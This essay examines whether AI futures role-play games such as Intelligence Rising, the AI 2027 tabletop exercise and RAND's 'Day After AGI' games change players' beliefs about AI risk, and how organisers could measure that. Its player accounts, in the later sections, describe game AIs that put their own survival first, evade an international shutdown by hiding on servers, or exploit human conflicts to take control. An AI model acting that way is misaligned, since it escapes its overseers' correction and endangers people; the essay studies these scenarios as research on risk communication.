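# Do AI futures games change players' beliefs about AI risk? The evidence and how to measure it

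## What these games are and what counts as a change of belief

An AI futures game is a facilitated role-play in which players act for governments, technology companies and sometimes AI systems as AI becomes more powerful. Many are tabletop exercises, which simulate a crisis through discussion and usually last between two hours and a day. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, trace the method to the wargames that Prussian officers used to teach strategy from the late eighteenth century. Business schools, doctors and diplomats later adopted it, and researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began to apply it to AI in 2017. Officials, AI company staff, students and journalists have played since then. Some organisers and players say that people leave these games with different views of how dangerous AI is, how soon it will arrive or what governments should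 do about it.

### A session from briefing to debrief

Intelligence Rising is the best-documented of the games. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes its mechanics in detail. A session takes about four hours and usually has eight to twelve players.

The facilitator, who runs the game and decides the results of players' actions, opens with a briefing. The slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, describe the dynamics they will encounter as "representative of the future of AI tech development". Players then divide into four teams: the US government, the Chinese government, an American technology company such as Alphabet and a Chinese one such as Tencent. In an early eight-player version, each team had two characters, for instance a president and a secretary of defense, and a sheet of key information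 on each. Players pursue their character's goals within real-world limits, though the organisers do not want them to be too cautious. Avin and colleagues suggest that one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10% chance of happening in reality.

The game is played in turns, each usually representing two years. The teams bargain, then each commits to its moves without seeing what the others have chosen. A team can take up to two policy actions, described in its own words, such as a tax, a treaty or the theft of a rival's research. It also divides its AI research effort among projects on a "technology tree", a chart showing which advances unlock others. Teams can make their moves openly or in secret. For example, a company can publicly sign a safety treaty and secretly continue the forbidden research, and only the facilitator will know.

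The facilitator then rules on what happened. Dice decide some results, and each team's scores for budget, soft power, hard power and cyber power affect others, but the facilitator also decides much on the spot. If the US team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may demand an extra check to represent opposition in Congress, or a contest of soft power to represent a court battle. If the governments agree a treaty, the facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it complies or cheats. The facilitator then describes the new state of the world to everyone, and the next turn begins. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators differ in how they decide matters such as nationalisation or the safety of an advanced AI system. Two groups could therefore make the same moves and end up in different futures.

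A game typically continues until some team builds what the organisers call radically transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as deeply as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Each team that builds it rolls to find out whether its system is safe, and one unsafe system makes the ending bad. Some endings are less clear. One early free-form game, with three players as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a universal basic income that kept most people content, and reports of an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can). Insiders' ratings of its safety ranged from 25% to 75%.

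In the debrief that follows, players step out of role and the facilitator reveals whatever was secret. Players judge how well their character did, say what surprised them and record where they think a ruling was wrong. Avin and colleagues regard this stage as crucial for helping players retain the lessons. It is also a convenient time to ask players what they now think about AI, but the facilitator, who has just spent four hours narrating the future, is in the room and may influence their answers.

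### Three families of game

Intelligence Rising grew out of a role-play that Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried in July 2017 with Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The game was free-form, with players choosing their own roles, until a 2019 design workshop in Oxford introduced four set teams, a technology tree and scores for each team's budget and power. An online version followed in 2020, and a charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, has overseen the game since 2022. The players have included students, AI company staff and people at think tanks and insurers.

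The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI. The group drew on more than a dozen runs of its exercise to write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until they far surpass people. The exercise begins partway through that scenario. According to the group's *About Us* page, play opens in April 2027, just after an American company has built an AI that outperforms human programmers and China has stolen a copy. The group has run the exercise more than 30 times, in four-hour sessions of 8 to 14 people. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an undated listing by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a version that opens in January 2028, with a facilitator called "Reality" and turns of about 30 minutes that each cover one to three months. The roles include the press and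 public, a company's safety team and the AIs themselves. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler recalls playing the AI in one session, where a dice roll determined that his character would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity.

RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs the shortest of the three, the "Day After AGI" exercises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour, two-turn format for 10 to 16 people, who need no preparation. The players form a committee of the US National Security Council, and the facilitator chairs it as National Security Advisor. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, they first respond to a huge cyberattack of unknown origin that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in game time, they learn that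 AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. At the end, the facilitator asks them to look back at their first decisions. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs across nine scenarios around October 2025, when the first report on the series came out. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page, there have now been hundreds. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports sessions using the format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials.

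### What organisers hope to achieve

Organisers give three kinds of reason for running these games, and each calls for a different test of success.

Some organisers run these games to improve their own understanding of possible futures, so a game can succeed even if no player changes their mind. The AI Futures Project says that its exercise has helped it think about how AGI might arrive, and that many participants have found it helpful for their own thinking.

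RAND mostly wants to prepare officials. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness", and notetakers record the issues players argue over and the capabilities and plans players wish they had. An official could leave better prepared for an AI crisis while thinking one just as unlikely as before.

The organisers of Intelligence Rising state aims that concern players' beliefs. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that the game exists partly to raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks from AI. CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page lists the game's first function as making radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible" to policy teams and students. Researchers can test whether the game has this effect.

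A game that sets out to make a future feel plausible has to start by assuming that future. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that their game compresses the arrival of transformative AI into about a decade, partly for drama. They add that experts disagree widely about the real pace, and that facilitators stress this in every debrief. The AI Futures exercise follows the timeline its own authors forecast. A player who leaves expecting AI sooner may have been persuaded by something that came up in play, or may just have grown used to the premise.

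### Risk estimates, timelines and policy preferences

Claims that a game changed someone's mind about AI usually run together three things that need separate questions.

A risk estimate is the probability a person gives to an AI-caused catastrophe, as defined in the question. "Will AI go badly?" is too vague because it could mean mass unemployment, a deadly cyberattack or human extinction. A player who has just played the Robot Insurgency may have the cyberattack in mind when the organiser meant extinction. A usable question names the event and a date, such as "How likely is it that AI will cause the death of more than a tenth of humanity before 2100?"

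A timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. The games use different levels, including radically transformative AI, an AI that can do a remote employee's job, and AGI, a term that Smith and colleagues note has no fully agreed meaning. A person's estimate for one level tells us little about their estimates for the others. It also helps to ask for the year by which they think the event is 50% likely, because people may answer "when do you expect it?" with their median, their single most likely year or the earliest date that worries them. A player's timeline can change without a corresponding change in their risk estimate. For example, they may come to think that AGI will arrive by 2030 and also that governments will cope.

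A policy preference is what a person, speaking for themselves, thinks governments or companies should do about AI. An in-role choice is a decision the player makes for the character. A player who, as president of China, orders a cyberattack on an American laboratory has not said what they want the real China to do. Preferences and in-role choices are harder to tell apart in RAND's format, which asks for only light role-play. Players represent an office's interests without being bound by them, and some have held senior government posts. When a player in this format recommends shutting down vulnerable systems, the advice might reflect the character's view, the player's or both.

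For each of these, a game can change a player's estimate, her confidence in it, or her knowledge. Suppose that before the game a player puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10%, and thinks anything from 1% to 40% would be reasonable. If she says 20% afterwards, her estimate has changed. If she still says 10% but now thinks the reasonable range is 5% to 15%, she has become more confident in the same estimate, and a survey that asks for a single number won't detect this. She may also have learned that a rival state could steal a company's most advanced model and still say 10%, perhaps because she also learned of a defence against it. New knowledge can raise an estimate, lower it or leave it unchanged, so a player's "awareness" can rise while her worry falls.

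A player may also simply have enjoyed the game. The evidence about players in the 2020 paper by Avin and colleagues is mostly about enjoyment. Satisfaction appeared high, most players said they would like to play again, and many wanted to read more about the organisations and strategies involved. These results are encouraging for anyone who runs workshops, and they show curiosity as well as enjoyment, but a player could report all of them without having changed their beliefs about AI risk, timelines or policy.

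### The ladder of evidence

Evidence that a game changed players' beliefs comes in four grades, from weakest to strongest.

- An organiser's impression can show which changes are worth looking for, but it cannot show how many players changed or by how much, because the organiser sees only what people say and do in the room and has a stake in the result.
- Self-reported change, a player's own statement after the game that it changed their mind, can show that the player feels a shift and perhaps what prompted it, but it cannot show where the player really stood beforehand, since people remember their old opinions badly and may sense what the organiser hopes to hear.
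- A matched before-and-after survey, which puts the same questions to the same people twice and links each person's answers, can show how far and in which direction those answers moved, but it cannot show that the game moved them when a news story, a talk on the same day or the act of answering twice might have done so.
- A comparison group of similar people who skip the game, or do something else, and answer the same questions can show how much of the movement would have happened anyway, most convincingly if chance decides who plays, but it cannot show that the new beliefs are more accurate than the old ones.

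The evidence for a single game can be on different rungs for different outcomes. A game might have matched answers on timelines, for example, but only a facilitator's recollection on policy. The wording of a claim also limits what it supports. The title of Adler's essay is a clear case of self-reported change, but "how I think about AI risk" could mean a higher probability, a lower one or a clearer picture of how things might go wrong. CSER says the Intelligence Rising team surveys participants before and after play, which would reach the third rung if the surveys link each person's answers. In 2025 Gruetzemacher and colleagues still described the evaluations of participants as forthcoming, though they had published the facilitators' own reflections on 43 games at length.

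## Reading organisers' impressions: the Intelligence Rising games

The Intelligence Rising team has published two papers, in 2020 and 2025, that include organisers' comments on how players responded to its games. Neither paper includes measurements of players' beliefs before or after a game, so any claims in them about changed minds are organisers' impressions, the weakest of the four grades of evidence. These impressions are still useful because the organisers name specific changes that a survey could look for, and explain how they reached their conclusions in enough detail for a reader to separate what they saw from what they concluded.

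### What the 2020 debriefs asked

By the time of the 2020 paper, Avin and colleagues had spent two years developing the game and run it at more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants each. Most of these were free-form games.

The facilitators' debrief questions are all about the game. They cover the characters' success, the final state of the world, surprises and disputed rulings. A player could answer them fully without revealing how dangerous she thinks AI is, or whether she thought the same before the game.

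The disagreements come closest to evidence about beliefs. A player who objects that no government would let a company keep such a system secret reveals something about how she thinks real governments behave. Avin and colleagues wanted the objections partly as a check on the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge, but did not publish them.

The organisers report little about players' reactions beyond the satisfaction and the wish to play again already mentioned. They give no figures and do not explain how they gathered the feedback or how many players gave it. They add that the game's main themes, such as cooperation between rivals and decisions under time pressure, seemed to matter to players and led them to engage more with those questions.

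The other results concern what happened during play. The free-form games raised a wide range of topics, from espionage and unemployment to AI and religion. A single game often touched on five or more, probably including some that players had never considered. In the newer, more structured version, Avin and colleagues noticed that players in almost all games kept pursuing more advanced AI with all the resources they could spare, even after earlier advances had proved risky or destabilising. The same pattern appeared in a stronger form in the 2025 paper.

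### How the 2025 paper collected its evidence

Gruetzemacher and colleagues released their paper as a preprint in 2024 and published it in the journal *Futures* in 2025. It covers 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, from September 2020 to July 2024. Shahar Avin facilitated 20 of the games, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, with some games shared. All three had helped to design the game, and they co-wrote the paper with Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any of the games and led the process of drawing out the others' reflections.

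1. After each game, the team encouraged the facilitator to fill in a form. It asked for the date, the place, the type of group, any changes to the format and an account of the main events in the early, middle, late and final stages. It also asked the facilitator to rank how far eleven themes had featured, including agreements between states or companies, military threats, espionage and competition for researchers. Facilitators completed the form for 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, they had also written a report for the client.
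2. Saeri prepared a document for each facilitator containing the forms from that person's own games, to refresh their memory.
3. In a discussion that Saeri led, the three facilitators agreed on three questions. They asked what policymakers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and player behaviours kept recurring, and how the facilitators' own views had changed.
4. Each facilitator, working alone, wrote a list of answers in bullet points.
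5. The group put the answers on an online whiteboard as virtual sticky notes. The three facilitators sorted them into clusters, labelled the clusters and added further observations as they talked.

This is a sensible way to pool experience, because each facilitator wrote a list before hearing the others, so no one person could set the agenda, and Saeri had no games of his own to defend. But the facilitators had shared lessons throughout the four years, and they acknowledge that their reflections are therefore not fully independent. For the 26 games without a form, they relied on memory, sometimes helped by a client report. They could have been recalling events from almost four years earlier, and people tend to remember dramatic games better than dull ones.

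The bigger problem for claims about players' beliefs is that the process wasn't designed to collect them. The form records the events of the game as the facilitator saw them. Neither the form items that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe nor the three agreed questions cover what players thought about AI. Most of the claims about players' beliefs come later in the paper, among insights that the researchers noticed while organising their material and that did not fit the main clusters. The exception is the claim that players come to appreciate how uncertain AI progress is, which the facilitators made when answering the question about their own views.

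The paper also covers only one form of the game. According to CSER, Intelligence Rising has had five versions for different audiences, including an educational board game. All 43 games used the online version's rules, though players sometimes met in person, and the paper excludes games that used a "policy tree" introduced in 2023. It pools the online and in-person games, although it reports that people in the same room were often more engaged and tended to be more creative. If a game changes players' minds by engaging them, its effect might differ between the two settings, and the pooled reflections cannot show whether it does.

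### Big changes and a newly normal topic

The boldest claim is that "big changes in players' beliefs are possible", which Gruetzemacher and colleagues say was not obvious to them when they began. They do not describe a player whose beliefs changed, or specify which belief changed, in which direction or by how much. The claim is very likely true, since a big change in one player over four years would be enough, but it does not support the much stronger claim that the game usually changes players' minds.

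They also claim that playing made transformative AI a normal topic among participants, so that people could openly discuss matters they might otherwise avoid at work as too speculative or controversial. The facilitators certainly heard such discussions, because the game requires them. Players in the company teams, for example, spend much of their time trying to persuade both governments that AI and its safety matter. A person can talk about radically transformative AI in this way for four hours and still regard it as fiction.

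The part about open discussion is easier to accept. Most of the games were for existing groups, such as the staff of a company or a think tank, whose members may find it easier to raise the subject once they have all heard their colleagues discuss it. That would be a real effect even if no member's estimate of the risk had changed. An organiser could check for it by asking a few weeks later whether the subject had come up again.

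Gruetzemacher and colleagues go further, writing that this kind of experience often conveys the size and speed of possible changes better than abstract discussion does. They did not run the comparison needed to know this, which would involve giving similar people a talk or seminar on the same material and comparing the results.

Avin and colleagues had earlier cited a 1974 article by H. A. DeWeerd that makes the idea plausible. DeWeerd found that readers tended to reject predictions that differed from their own, but would accept the same events once they had become history. A role-play might avoid this reaction by letting players live through the events as a kind of history. But if players accept the events because they have agreed to play, they may go back to rejecting them afterwards.

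### Uncertainty, humility and empathy

The facilitators report that participants generally arrive with some confidence in their beliefs about AI progress, and that the game makes them appreciate how uncertain that progress is. It is hard to see how a facilitator could judge such a change in confidence for a whole group. A player who speaks firmly in the briefing and hesitantly in the debrief may have become less sure, but may also just be tired or have realised that others in the room know more.

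The claim also does not imply that players would move in the same direction. A player who was sure that AI would change little might leave thinking that it could change a great deal, while one who was sure that AGI would arrive in three years might leave less certain. Both would have learned the same lesson about uncertainty, but the average of their timelines might not change.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that many participants also became humbler about strategy because they saw other actors with conflicting goals frustrate their plans. The paper offers plenty of evidence that plans failed. In almost every game, some team stole AI models or research secrets, and the victim often didn't find out until late in play. Some players then discovered that neglecting security might have wasted their whole effort. Few games had a treaty to slow AI or develop it jointly, and at least one team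 with substantial AI resources usually broke it. The game's score for global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10, might drop to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

The facilitators saw these events happen, but it is an inference that players drew a general lesson about strategy from them. Some may have drawn a narrower one, for example that their opponents were good liars or that they should have spent more on cyber defence. The narrower lesson may be better supported. The facilitators say that the game draws attention to cybersecurity and computing power, which they think people often undervalue when they discuss AI. They also added a way to model computing power to the game at one participant's request. The request is a small record of a player's behaviour, though it comes from one person who may already have cared about the subject.

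Role-play is also supposed to foster empathy. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, players who act for different organisations learn about their motives and constraints and become less inclined to accept simple stories about who should lead AI development. The facilitators could see players arguing from positions other than their own, but not whether they understood the real organisations any better, and some of the facilitators' other observations give reason to doubt it. Players came mainly from the United States and Europe, and many were much more comfortable playing Western actors than Chinese ones. The facilitators were unsure whether confident portrayals were accurate. Even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other when an in-game election required it.

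Playing a role can also make people more partisan. Avin and colleagues cite work from 1995 by Babcock and colleagues, who found that people given different roles interpreted the same briefing material differently and made biased judgements. A player on the Chinese government team might therefore become more sympathetic to China's position, while a player on the American team might become more suspicious of it after China steals the team's secrets. To test for empathy, an organiser would need to ask players about the other actors as well as their own, and analyse the answers separately for each team.

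### From privacy to catastrophe

Gruetzemacher and colleagues claim that players' concerns shifted during the game, a change the facilitators were well placed to notice. In the first couple of turns, players tended to worry about data privacy, disinformation and algorithmic bias (AI systems treating some groups unfairly). Later, their attention typically moved to catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The shift was especially marked in games played before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Gruetzemacher and colleagues see this as a sign that the game helps players recognise how varied and severe the effects of AI could be.

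A simpler explanation is that the game's scenario changes. The AI becomes more powerful every turn, and the game includes a set of predefined "concerns", which are harms that come with particular uses of AI and that players can try to reduce. In the first turn, the facilitator describes a world much like the present, where privacy and disinformation are pressing problems. By the last turn, several teams may be about to build a system that could end civilisation. Players who discuss catastrophe at that point are responding sensibly to what the facilitator has told them, and they might worry about privacy again once the game ends.

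The paper reports that some players on government teams were still working on misinformation, data governance and autonomous weapons while companies were pursuing radically transformative AI. It lists this as an example of slow and reactive policymaking. These players may also have continued to think such problems deserved a government's attention, or they may have thought a real government would behave this way.

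The qualification about ChatGPT also matters because the facilitators noticed that players' prior knowledge of AI risk increased over the four years. A player in 2021 may have first encountered the idea of an AI catastrophe in the third turn, whereas a player in 2024 had probably read about it in the news. If the game does widen people's concerns, it probably has less effect now than when the facilitators formed much of their impression.

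Players also often objected to the game's scenario in which a single company becomes rich and powerful enough to control the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues allow that the objection may be realistic, but they discuss it as a possible misconception and suggest that players may struggle to imagine extreme outcomes, even ones with precedents such as the East India Company. The facilitators thus saw players' growing worry about catastrophe as a broader perspective, but their doubt that one company could take over as a potential blind spot. People who have designed a game to teach something will naturally read players' reactions in this way, and they are then likely to count agreement as learning. A neutral observer might have recorded the same conversations differently.

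### How much weight the impressions can bear

Gruetzemacher and colleagues end their main passage on players by saying that it should be read as facilitators' impressions, formed through direct contact with players during and immediately after games. This caveat is easy to miss because the sentences before it mostly describe players' gains as facts.

The facilitators' impressions are limited in two ways. First, they cover only the session itself. A player whose game has just ended in catastrophe may feel differently about AI for an evening, and the facilitators had no systematic way of finding out what players thought a month later. Second, the facilitators heard mostly from players who chose to speak. A player who found the scenario silly may well have kept quiet, especially if an employer had arranged the session.

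The organisers also have an interest in the result. One of the game's stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, and clients paid for roughly half of the sessions. The paper discloses this and adds that facilitators often waived their fee. Groups mostly found the game by word of mouth, and most players already knew more about AI than the general public, which limits how far impressions of them apply to other people.

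The impressions may still be accurate. Three people who have watched 43 groups play probably know something about how players react, and they describe a wider range of changes than a survey designer would think of without their help. An organiser could turn most of their claims into questions for players. To test the claim about catastrophe, for example, an organiser could ask each player, before the briefing and again after the debrief, to rank the AI problems that the real government should deal with this year.

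### No team delayed deployment

Near the end of a game, a team that has built radically transformative AI must decide whether to deploy it. In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offered that team the option of waiting. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team in the games they observed delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, even though players in company roles had talked about the importance of safety and many players knew about the risks from their work or studies.

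The finding seems to conflict with another in the same paper, that players frequently got better results by pausing AI development before it reached AGI or a comparable level, and that such pauses often prevented catastrophe. The two are consistent if the pauses came earlier, while teams could still negotiate and check each other's work, and the refusals came at the last moment. The paper describes the cautious approach as perhaps less realistic. It does not report how many games included an early pause, or how many reached the point where a team had to choose whether to deploy.

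The rules help to explain the last-minute refusals. Each team has its own conditions for winning, and more than one team often reaches radically transformative AI in the final turn. A company that waits may lose to a rival whose system is no safer, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad outcome for everyone. Because the game is about to end, a team that delays also has no later turn in which to benefit. A player could be very frightened of the technology and still conclude that the chief executive she is playing would go ahead.

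For this reason, the finding does not show that players left unworried. But it is a problem for anyone who cites behaviour in the game as evidence of changed beliefs. If a team's decision to deploy an unsafe system is attributed to its characters, the growing talk of catastrophe in later turns should be too. An organiser who counts the talk as a change in players' beliefs but excuses the deployment as good role-playing is using evidence selectively. To find out what the players themselves think, the facilitator could ask the deploying team, once out of role, whether they would want a real company in that position to wait.

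The press has sometimes treated the games as evidence about the real world. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that the project "validates growing alarm" that runaway competition will lead to the reckless adoption of unsafe technology. Games can show how such a race might unfold, and it is striking that well-informed players never stopped at the brink. But the designers built competition into the game, and they acknowledge that, as designers and facilitators, they push its stories in particular directions. Readers who believe a race is dangerous because of these games are relying largely on the designers' own view.

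### How the facilitators changed their own minds

The paper's clearest accounts of changed belief are about the three facilitators. Their third question asked how their views had evolved through running the game, and they answered in some detail. These answers are self-reports, which are evidence one grade stronger than the facilitators' impressions of players.

The facilitators became much more concerned about a race between states, above all that it could lead to war. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from reaching radically transformative AI, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. The facilitators came to think that a real government in second place would probably feel justified in attacking too. Without an earlier agreement to respect other states' independence, it might see the leader's new system as a threat to its existence.

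They also became more willing to accept a future in which China "wins" the race. Their reasoning has three parts:

- Players acting as the Chinese government tended to give priority to safety, so games that China won were often games in which the teams had reduced the risk from AI as far as they could.
- Even when safety work had gone well, games often ended badly because the side that was behind started a conflict to keep its rival's values from dominating the world.
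- If Western countries lost the race but kept their independence and values, the result would still be far better than a global catastrophe.

The authors live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, so they would not have found this conclusion comfortable. That makes it more believable that their views really changed. It is less clear that the game gave them good grounds for the change. The first part of the conclusion depends on how players, mostly from the West, imagined that China would behave, and the facilitators doubted that players portrayed unfamiliar actors accurately. Games in which these players portrayed a careful China are therefore weak evidence about how the real China would behave. The third part does not depend on the games. A person could accept it after a few minutes' thought, although seeing many races end in war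 may have made it feel more urgent.

Other changes were less specific. The facilitators say that the uncertainty of the subject became more "visceral" to them and that they swing between optimism and pessimism about the outcome. All three are very confident that the world will be dramatically different in 10 or 20 years, but they do not know whether it will be better or worse. They also concluded that information and lobbying are not enough to change how companies and governments develop AI, and that changing these actors' incentives is crucial. If they are right, a game intended to raise awareness may not change what officials do, because an official could leave a session with new beliefs about AI and return to a job that rewards the same decisions as before.

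We should not expect similar changes in ordinary players. Each facilitator ran at least 15 games in the period, while a typical player plays one. Facilitators also see every secret move and have to work out the consequences of each action, which is more demanding than playing one role. All three were researchers who already worked on the future of AI, and the paper notes that they are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. Running so many games gave them more opportunity to change their minds than a single session would, but they already took AI risk seriously, so their views on that question had less room to change than a sceptical newcomer's.

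The organisers also can't separate the game's influence from everything else that happened in those years. ChatGPT came out about halfway through the period. The game had assumed fast progress from the start, and real progress turned out to be closer to that assumption than its designers had expected. They say their reasons for taking rapid progress seriously come from running the game "or from our other research activities". They had no record of their 2020 views to compare with, so they relied on memory after four years of discussing these questions with one another.

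### The survey and interview study

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that a separate project is using surveys and interviews to assess the game's influence on players more rigorously. In their 2024 preprint, they cited it as forthcoming work by Mani and colleagues. Lara Mani had helped develop the online version of the game. In the 2025 journal version, they name no authors for the study and say it will be published "in due course".

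As of October 2026, the study does not appear to have been published. Some of the data may already exist, since the introduction to the 2025 paper mentions evaluations the team has conducted with participants. But the organisers have not released any figures or said how many players answered, what they were asked, or how long after the game they were interviewed. So far, the Intelligence Rising team has documented changed views at any length only for the three people who ran the games.

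## Using debriefs and players' own accounts

Players can report which of their beliefs changed, whether an idea came to seem more or less likely, and what in the game changed their minds, while a facilitator can only guess.

One player gave all three after an Intelligence Rising game, in a joint account that several players and their facilitator posted online. The US team had spent several turns building a treaty that would require the United States and China to stop their own companies from developing more powerful AI. When China came close to an unbeatable lead in cyber power, this player, a member of the US team, agreed to ignore Alphabet's research into cyber weapons. Alphabet openly pursued AGI instead. The US team had already used both its actions for the turn, and the player couldn't think of a response in the two minutes left. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters, and the US president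 later used nuclear weapons.

One player wrote afterwards that the game had given them their first gut sense of how a few bad minutes could end in everyone's destruction. Two minutes of play had made it more believable to them that a hurried mistake could cause a catastrophe. But the player gave no probability, so we can't tell whether their risk estimate changed.

### A procedure for the debrief

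An organiser can collect accounts as specific as this from every player in about a quarter of an hour, with a sheet of paper for each.

1. Reveal the secret moves, then ask everyone to write alone before anyone discusses the game. Once people start talking, the most confident speaker tends to decide what the lessons were. The reveal has to come first because it can reverse a lesson. In a story that circulates about one such exercise, the American AI kept announcing that it was holding back its abilities, and its horrified allies assumed that it had turned against them. After the game, the player explained that the AI had been on their side and wanted a smooth transition. Anyone who had written their reflections before hearing this would have recorded a lesson about treacherous AI.
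2. Ask what became less likely as well as what became more likely, and accept "nothing changed" as an answer. A question such as "What did you learn about the dangers of AI?" has no place for a player who now thinks that governments would cope better than she had expected.
3. Ask for the moment in the game that caused each change. The cause might be an argument from another player, a dice roll, a ruling by the facilitator or the opening briefing. An argument may be a good reason to change one's mind about the real world, but a dice roll is not.
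4. Ask players to write down the role they played and the part of the game they trusted least. A player who spent four hours as a frustrated safety researcher will probably take away different lessons from one who spent them as a president. The doubts let a reader check whether a lesson depends on something that the player did not find believable.

The organiser should collect every sheet, including the blank ones. Players wrote most of the published accounts on their own initiative, days or months after playing, so these accounts meet only some of the conditions.

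### What players of the AI Futures exercise report

Most of what these players describe is strategic insight, meaning a new idea about how events might unfold or which moves would work. Adler already believed that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, so the game can't have taught him this. He says the game gave him a perspective on trying to succeed as a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what people intended. He adds that his plans were probably all worse than those a real superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) would devise. The game may therefore have made an AI takeover look harder than it would be, although the players acting for governments also had far less time and help than real governments would.

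Another player has described two variants of the exercise. In one, the script gave the United States a government much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the player expects the real one to be. That government led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the other, China had the worried and competent government, and the AIs won easily.

The player attributed the difference to bargaining power. If the United States refuses a deal, it will probably win the race, so China gains from almost any agreement that gives it a share of the future. China has little to offer an American government that doesn't fear an AI takeover. In the game, China could not even persuade partners such as Brazil to support its proposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. The player's account makes clear which belief changed and why, but it rests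 on one group's game. A member of the AI Futures team thought that China could have played more boldly and wanted to try the variant again.

The same player drew a second lesson, that once AI systems give good enough advice, every powerful person will have to consult one, and a persuasive AI could use the conflicts between these people to take control long before it was superhuman. The player was not sure that real AI systems would be as persuasive as those in the game, but concluded that developers should perhaps err towards AI that accepts correction and avoids undue influence on its users. The player thus stated a policy preference, the event behind it, and a reason to doubt it.

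In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a player recalls a session in Washington that suggests a different lesson about stopping AI. The exercise was based on *AI 2027*, and well-known AI thinkers and current and former officials were in the room. An AI openly went rogue, and the players shut AI down internationally, even unplugging the servers. This took a few months of game time, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and find a way to expand its power.

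One group learned that a pause can save humanity, and another that a shutdown can come too late. Both could be right, since the successful pause was a planned agreement and the failed shutdown was a response to an AI that had already gone rogue. But players normally attend only one session, so the organisers' choice of scenario may largely determine what they learn about pausing.

The players in the Washington game judged at the end that the AI would win, and did not play out its victory. Their agreement would be more informative if each had written down a verdict before hearing the others. The essay uses the game to illustrate the argument that a single rogue superintelligence might be enough to destroy humanity, and that developers should therefore show continued restraint. The player who wrote it presents the basic claim as classic thinking about AI risk, and does not say whether the game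 produced this view or was only a good way to illustrate it.

Timelines are mainly a premise in these accounts, because the exercise follows its authors' forecast. The China variant began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to act. Players in such a session have no reason to argue about when superintelligence will arrive, so their reflections are unlikely to show whether the game changed their forecasts.

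### A 90-minute game and a six-hour one

Besides the AI Futures exercise, players have written about *The Endgame*, a megagame (a role-play for several dozen people in many teams) by D. Scott Phoenix. About 40 players tested it in Berkeley over three rounds, representing AI companies, the US and Chinese governments, investors, the public and the AI itself.

One of the testers, a game designer new to AI safety, discussed the session in *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* (2026). The designer is shocked by how many educated people do not understand how serious the AI safety problem is, and admits to not having understood it a month earlier either. This is a change in risk belief, but the playtest had taken place only that week. The designer does not credit the game with the change, and the rest of that month probably contributed more. If a questionnaire given straight after the game had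 included a question such as "Are you more worried about AI than you used to be?", the designer would have answered "yes", which would have encouraged the organiser to attribute the change to the game.

Someone who had played both games commented on the post that *The Endgame* took an hour and a half and the AI Futures exercise more than six hours, but that they had perhaps learned about as much from each. The exercise usually takes four hours, so the session may have overrun, or the player may have counted the briefing and the discussion.

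If the comparison holds generally, organisers could reach several times as many people for the same effort. But the player did not say what they learned, and someone who learned very little from either game could have written the same comment. The order of the games matters too, because someone who has already played one AI game knows the main ideas and has less to learn from the next. Before using the comparison, an organiser would need to ask what the player learned from each session and whether the shorter game only refreshed the lessons of the longer one.

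### Doubts about the simulation

The same player was frustrated with both formats. They wanted to trust the simulation to respond accurately to players' creative strategies, but felt that its responses were limited because the facilitator had to make decisions quickly. Such a player may still learn from the other people in the room, but has less reason to believe that a strategy that failed in the game would fail in reality.

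The designer's criticisms of *The Endgame* are more detailed. Players had no budgets or other fixed limits, so a company could declare that it had released a new model, and the facilitator decided what each team could do. Some players were unsure whether the AI team represented a superintelligence with its own goals or criminals misusing a powerful model. The three people who played the public had little to do for two rounds, then decided to launch some sort of coup. The designer also suspects that including only the American and Chinese governments almost builds conflict between them into the game. A player who left more worried about war between the two countries might have been responding to the choice of teams.

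Players of the Intelligence Rising game had similar doubts, and one of them affects the lesson about two bad minutes. The Alphabet player wanted to research AGI in secret but did not understand how secret actions worked, and so did it openly. This misunderstanding was part of what started the crisis. The facilitator also thought Alphabet should have acted in secret, and would have used dice to decide whether it succeeded. Real companies and governments make mistakes under pressure, so the lesson may still be sound. But readers can tell how far to discount it only because the Alphabet player wrote an account too.

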